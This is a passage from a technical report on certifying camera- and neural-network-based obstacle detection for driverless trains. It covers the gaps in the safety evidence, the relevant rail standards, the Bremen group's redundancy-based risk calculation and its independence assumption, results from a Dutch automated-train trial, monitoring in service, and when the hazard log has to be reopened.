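| A defined process for writing the ODD | Inadequate specification of the ODD |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing understanding of the data; poor model design choices |
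| Records and a user manual | Inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders |
| Checks on the data | Discriminative data bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting |
| Tests of the trained network | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Established software practice, tests on the real hardware and field tests | Integration issues; AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
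| **Not shown to be controlled** | **Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift** |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift, a change in what counts as an obstacle |

The reasons for the four gaps differ. For synthetic data, the project had a theoretical argument but could not show that artificial images were a good enough substitute for real ones, and Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had. For corner cases, it lacked methods to find the rare, difficult situations within the ODD and to recognise unfamiliar ones during operation. The project did no work on uncertainty. Methods exist for data drift, where the scenes in service gradually diverge from the training data, but the project had not applied them to its train.

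These gaps matter a lot for row 4. Real obstacles are rare, so artificial images are an obvious way to get enough test cases, but the project could not show that results from artificial images apply to real ones. The other gaps concern unfamiliar or changing scenes, where a detector is most likely to do worse than in its tests. The 17 concerns with proposed evidence are mostly about whether the developers worked carefully, which is necessary, but a carefully developed detector can still miss too many obstacles.

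### What the rail standards offer

A team cannot fill these gaps by following a rail standard. The abstract discussion in Annex C of EN 50716 can help a team decide what to discuss, but it does not specify what miss rate an assessor should accept. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet either.

EN 50129, which covers safety-related electronic signalling systems, allows designers to count redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. A network's inability to recognise an obstacle is a systematic error, so adding a second network does not count as protection against it.

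Researchers in Bremen therefore turned to ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety case to include errors left over from imperfect training. The standard's examples and checklists are mainly about road vehicles, and it sets no failure rates for safety integrity levels (SILs).

### The Bremen risk assessment

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska tried to calculate an hourly hazard rate for a driverless freight train in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023). Later that year, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues expanded the work in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They set a limit of 1E-7 per hour, reasoning that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They assigned this limit to SIL 3, but by the ranges given earlier, a rate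 of exactly 1E-7 is in SIL 2, and only lower rates require SIL 3.

Their detector consists of three modules. Each has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module, and if the channels disagree about the distance, the module uses the shorter one. A second voter compares the three modules and makes the train brake unless all of them report a clear line. An obstacle therefore goes unreported only if all six channels miss it, or if a voter fails, which they calculated to be much less likely.

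Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. From published results, they judged that no channel available in 2023 would miss fewer than 2%. The rest is multiplication:

- One module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of obstacles.
- Three modules miss 0.0016 × 0.0016 × 0.0016, or about 4.1E-9.
- With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the hazard rate is 4.1E-9 × 2 ÷ 24, or about 3.4E-10 per hour.

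This is almost 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have a rate of about 1.3E-4 per hour, which is more than 1,000 times too high. (The first paper gives 6E-5 for the single module, which does not match its own inputs. The longer report gives the correct figure.)

The calculation converts errors to an hourly rate sensibly, because it counts each encounter once and assumes no benefit from repeated images. Its definition of the hazard is less suitable for row 4. Gleirscher and colleagues defined the hazard as an unreported obstacle within the detector's range, but row 4 also includes obstacles that are reported too late. If the detector's range is shorter than the train's stopping distance, the train will hit some obstacles even though all six channels detect them.

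### How they would measure the misses

The 4% was an assumption, but the Bremen group also proposed a way to measure how often a real network misses obstacles. The simple method is to show the network many pictures of obstacles and count its misses. Confirming a very small error rate this way takes an enormous number of pictures. Gleirscher and colleagues cited an estimate of 1E13 samples for an error rate of about 1E-12.

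In their alternative, they first use the network's internal structure to divide the pictures into classes, so that the network treats all the pictures in a class alike. They then draw pictures at random from a large collection until they have at least one from every class. The number of draws depends mostly on the rarest classes, just as the number of packets needed to complete a football sticker album depends mostly on the rarest stickers.

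The testers most need to know whether the collection contains another class, made up of obstacles the network does not recognise, that they have not yet drawn. If such a class makes up 1 in 10,000 pictures in the collection, the chance of drawing 30,000 pictures without finding it is about 5%. So if the testers draw 30,000 and find no new class, they can be fairly confident that any missing class makes up less than 1 in 10,000 pictures. If they do find one, they retrain the network, calculate new classes and start again.

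A team could learn more from this than from a simple count, because it links the misses to groups of similar pictures. But the collection must contain obstacles in roughly the proportions in which trains meet them. If it has no pictures of overturned trailers, drawing more pictures from it will not reveal that the network cannot recognise one. The open railway data sets mentioned earlier are short of such rare events.

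### Testing the independence assumption

Nearly all of the improvement from 4% to 4.1E-9 comes from assuming that the six channels miss obstacles independently. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose that all six miss the obstacle for the same reason in a small share of encounters, and that their misses are independent in the rest.

| Share of encounters in which all six channels miss together | Hazard rate per hour |
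|---|---|
| None | 3.4E-10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.4E-8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3E-7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3E-6 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3E-4 |

The detector meets the limit of 1E-7 only if common misses occur in fewer than about 1 in 830,000 encounters. At two encounters a day, a single train would average less than one such miss every 1,100 years. By the rule of thumb above, a team would need about 2.5 million encounters without a common miss to confirm that the rate is this low.

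Gleirscher and colleagues considered common causes of failure. They expected the cameras to detect thick fog because successive images would be identical and show no shapes, and snow or sand because the images would look like random noise. At least one channel would then report a failure, and the train would stop. This is plausible for thick fog. In thinner fog, however, the camera may still show the rails and masts nearby while a tree 400 metres away is invisible. This check might not find anything wrong, because the images contain clear shapes and change as the train moves.

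For other causes, they proposed comparing how the channels reached their results. For example, one channel may recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. A program identifies which pixels each channel relied on, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

This is a good way to find channels that are too similar, but passing the test is weak evidence for a limit of 1 in 830,000. Two channels that recognise a car by different parts will both miss it if a snowdrift covers the whole car. A test on a few thousand pictures may also contain no example of a cause of failure that affects one encounter in 100,000. Using a different type of sensor for some of the modules would probably help more. Radar does not need light, and the Bremen group suggested adding radar or lidar to reduce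 the hazard rate further.

### Can such a train be certified?

Peleska and colleagues claimed that driverless freight trains with this design "are indeed certifiable today". Their argument is stronger than the calculation alone because they kept AI out of the equipment that determines when to brake, so engineers can assess most of the train by the usual rail standards and need ANSI/UL 4600 only for perception. They also limited the claim to freight and metro trains running at no more than 120 km/h, because they had found no reliable data on camera-based detection at higher speeds. They considered unstaffed high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

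However, they described the exercise as a thought experiment. No authority had certified such a train, and the error rates were estimates that rail experts found plausible, not measurements from the proposed detector. Three of their assumptions also conflict with the collision worksheet:

- They left other trains out of obstacle detection because the signalling system keeps trains apart. This does not apply in On Sight mode or during coupling, when the train ahead is exactly what perception has to find.
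- They stopped considering the module that monitors the train's condition, because it was unclear how well it would have to work. Row 9, in which a damaged train keeps running, therefore remains open.
- They treated false alarms as a problem for availability only. With three modules that can each stop the train, false alarms become more frequent, and row 10 shows that a needless stop can put passengers in danger.

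The Bremen work shows that unreliable channels could in principle form a detector good enough for slow freight trains. It also shows that a team most needs to measure how often all the channels fail together. Until someone has measured this on a real detector, it is premature to claim that such trains can be certified.

The EU's target rates do not apply to systematic errors, such as a network's failure to recognise a certain tree. The Bremen group could still treat these errors as having a rate because trains meet different obstacles at unpredictable times. That rate depends on the line as well as the network, so it changes if the mix of obstacles changes, even when the network stays the same.

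### What the European trials add

The most recent evidence from a working railway is the GoA4 train trial mentioned earlier. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) reported 49 runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands from June to September 2025. The train covered about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes of automatic operation. It ran among normal traffic with a safety driver aboard and no passengers. Most runs were in daylight and in dry or slightly wet weather.

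The collision avoidance system recognised buffer stops and trains waiting to be coupled, and the train consistently stopped at least 15 metres away. The train slowed down when people stood close to the platform edge. In separate tests with a stationary train, a person on or very near the track triggered a stop. In tests where the perception system reported a fault, the train braked and stayed still until the fault had cleared.

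Braakman and colleagues trained the detector on labelled pictures from their own tests. It recognised people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, and found the most relevant obstacles in the test scenarios. The results show that perception, processing and braking can work together on a real train, which no calculation could have established.

These results are still very far from evidence for a TFFR. Even if the detector had made no dangerous errors, 9.75 hours would only support a rate below about 0.3 per hour. Supporting a rate of 1E-7 per hour takes about 30 million hours without a failure, roughly three million times as long. Many of the obstacles were also things that railway staff expect to find in those places, such as a buffer stop at the end of a track.

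Range is a more immediate problem. In good daylight, the cameras detected people at 50 to 70 metres and trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. With the braking figures used earlier, a train can stop within 50 metres from about 25 km/h and within 90 metres from about 36 km/h. From 125 km/h, the line speed between the two towns, the same train would need about 930 metres. The detector's range may therefore be enough for moving slowly around a yard, but it is too short for stopping before a person on the main line at full speed, and longer testing would not change that.

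Braakman and colleagues said the trial took place under controlled "happy-flow" conditions, and they listed night, severe weather and equipment failures among the subjects for future work. Their results could support a hazard log entry for slow movements in a yard by day, but the entry would also need a measured miss rate.

### Monitoring the detector in service

Once trains are running, a team can collect evidence that no test track provides. An obstacle that is hard to see at 420 metres is usually obvious at 50. If the train stores its images, engineers can work back from the moment the obstacle became obvious to find when the detector should have reported it. This gives them a range and a delay for each real obstacle.

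When the detector fails to report an obstacle, nothing in its records marks the event. The railway therefore needs other sources of evidence, such as impact sensors, track inspections, reports from drivers of other trains, and human checks of a sample of images in which the detector found nothing.

Disagreements between channels are useful too. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, they should disagree about roughly 8% of them. A sudden rise in disagreements may mean that a camera is dirty or that the line looks different in a new season. But the number of disagreements cannot reveal the most dangerous errors, because channels that all miss the same obstacle agree.

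The safe.trAIn project included monitoring in a continuous cycle of development and assessment. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) explains the need for this cycle, in which developers repeatedly improve, verify and assess the learned functions. In the version Zeller and Schnitzer described, the train enters service only after an independent assessment of its safety case. A railway that installs new detector versions every month would therefore need assessors who can work at that pace.

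### When to reopen the hazard log

A change to the detector, the train or the line may invalidate only some of the evidence. The team can save work by rechecking only the highest level of the collision chain that the change affects and everything below it.

| Change | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the same task | Evidence | Miss rate in every condition; common misses with other channels |
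| Retraining that adds a new output | System hazards | What happens if the new output is wrong, late or missing |
| New line | Accidents | What the train can hit; barriers; conditions; how often it meets obstacles |
| New sensor | Barriers and TFFR | Shared causes of failure; self-tests; range and permitted speed; training data |
| Incident | Evidence, then upwards | The first level that does not account for what happened |

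After developers retrain a network, the team has to repeat all the tests for row 4, including those for conditions the developers did not intend to change. It also has to compare the new network with the other channels again. If developers train two networks on the same new pictures to improve both, the networks may start to miss the same obstacles. Each would then do better in its own tests, but the detector as a whole could become worse.

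Moving a detector to a new line can make it inadequate even if its software stays the same. If the train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, the tolerable share of misses falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the team needs ten times as many test encounters. The new line may also have level crossings or grazing animals that the old one lacked. The team should therefore start by reviewing the list of things the train can hit, and the fences and other barriers the team relied on before.

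A new sensor doesn't change the wording of row 4, but the barriers need checking because the sensor may share a power supply or a window with an old one. Pictures from the old camera may no longer represent what the detector receives, so the team cannot simply reuse earlier test results. If the new sensor has a longer range and the railway wants to run trains faster as a result, the limits in rows 3 and 4 have to change together.

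Suppose a train hits a cable drum that the detector did not report. The team should first check whether the miss is compatible with the accepted miss rate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000 obstacles, the chance of at least one miss in the first 100 obstacles is about 10%, so a single miss does not prove that the estimate was wrong. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so a second miss among those 100 would be strong evidence against the estimate.

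The team then works up the chain. If the drum lay in deep shade and nobody had tested the detector in deep shade, the list of conditions needs a new entry. If the detector reported the drum but the message was lost during a switch to a reserve computer, the worksheet needs a new system hazard. If the drum caused a kind of accident that nobody had listed, the team has to start again from the top of the chain. Near misses need the same analysis, since a drum that rolls off the track just in time reveals the same weakness.

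Every train with the same version of the detector may have the same weakness, so the railway should act before the full analysis is finished. It can reduce speed on similar stretches of line the same day and restore normal speed once the team has new evidence.
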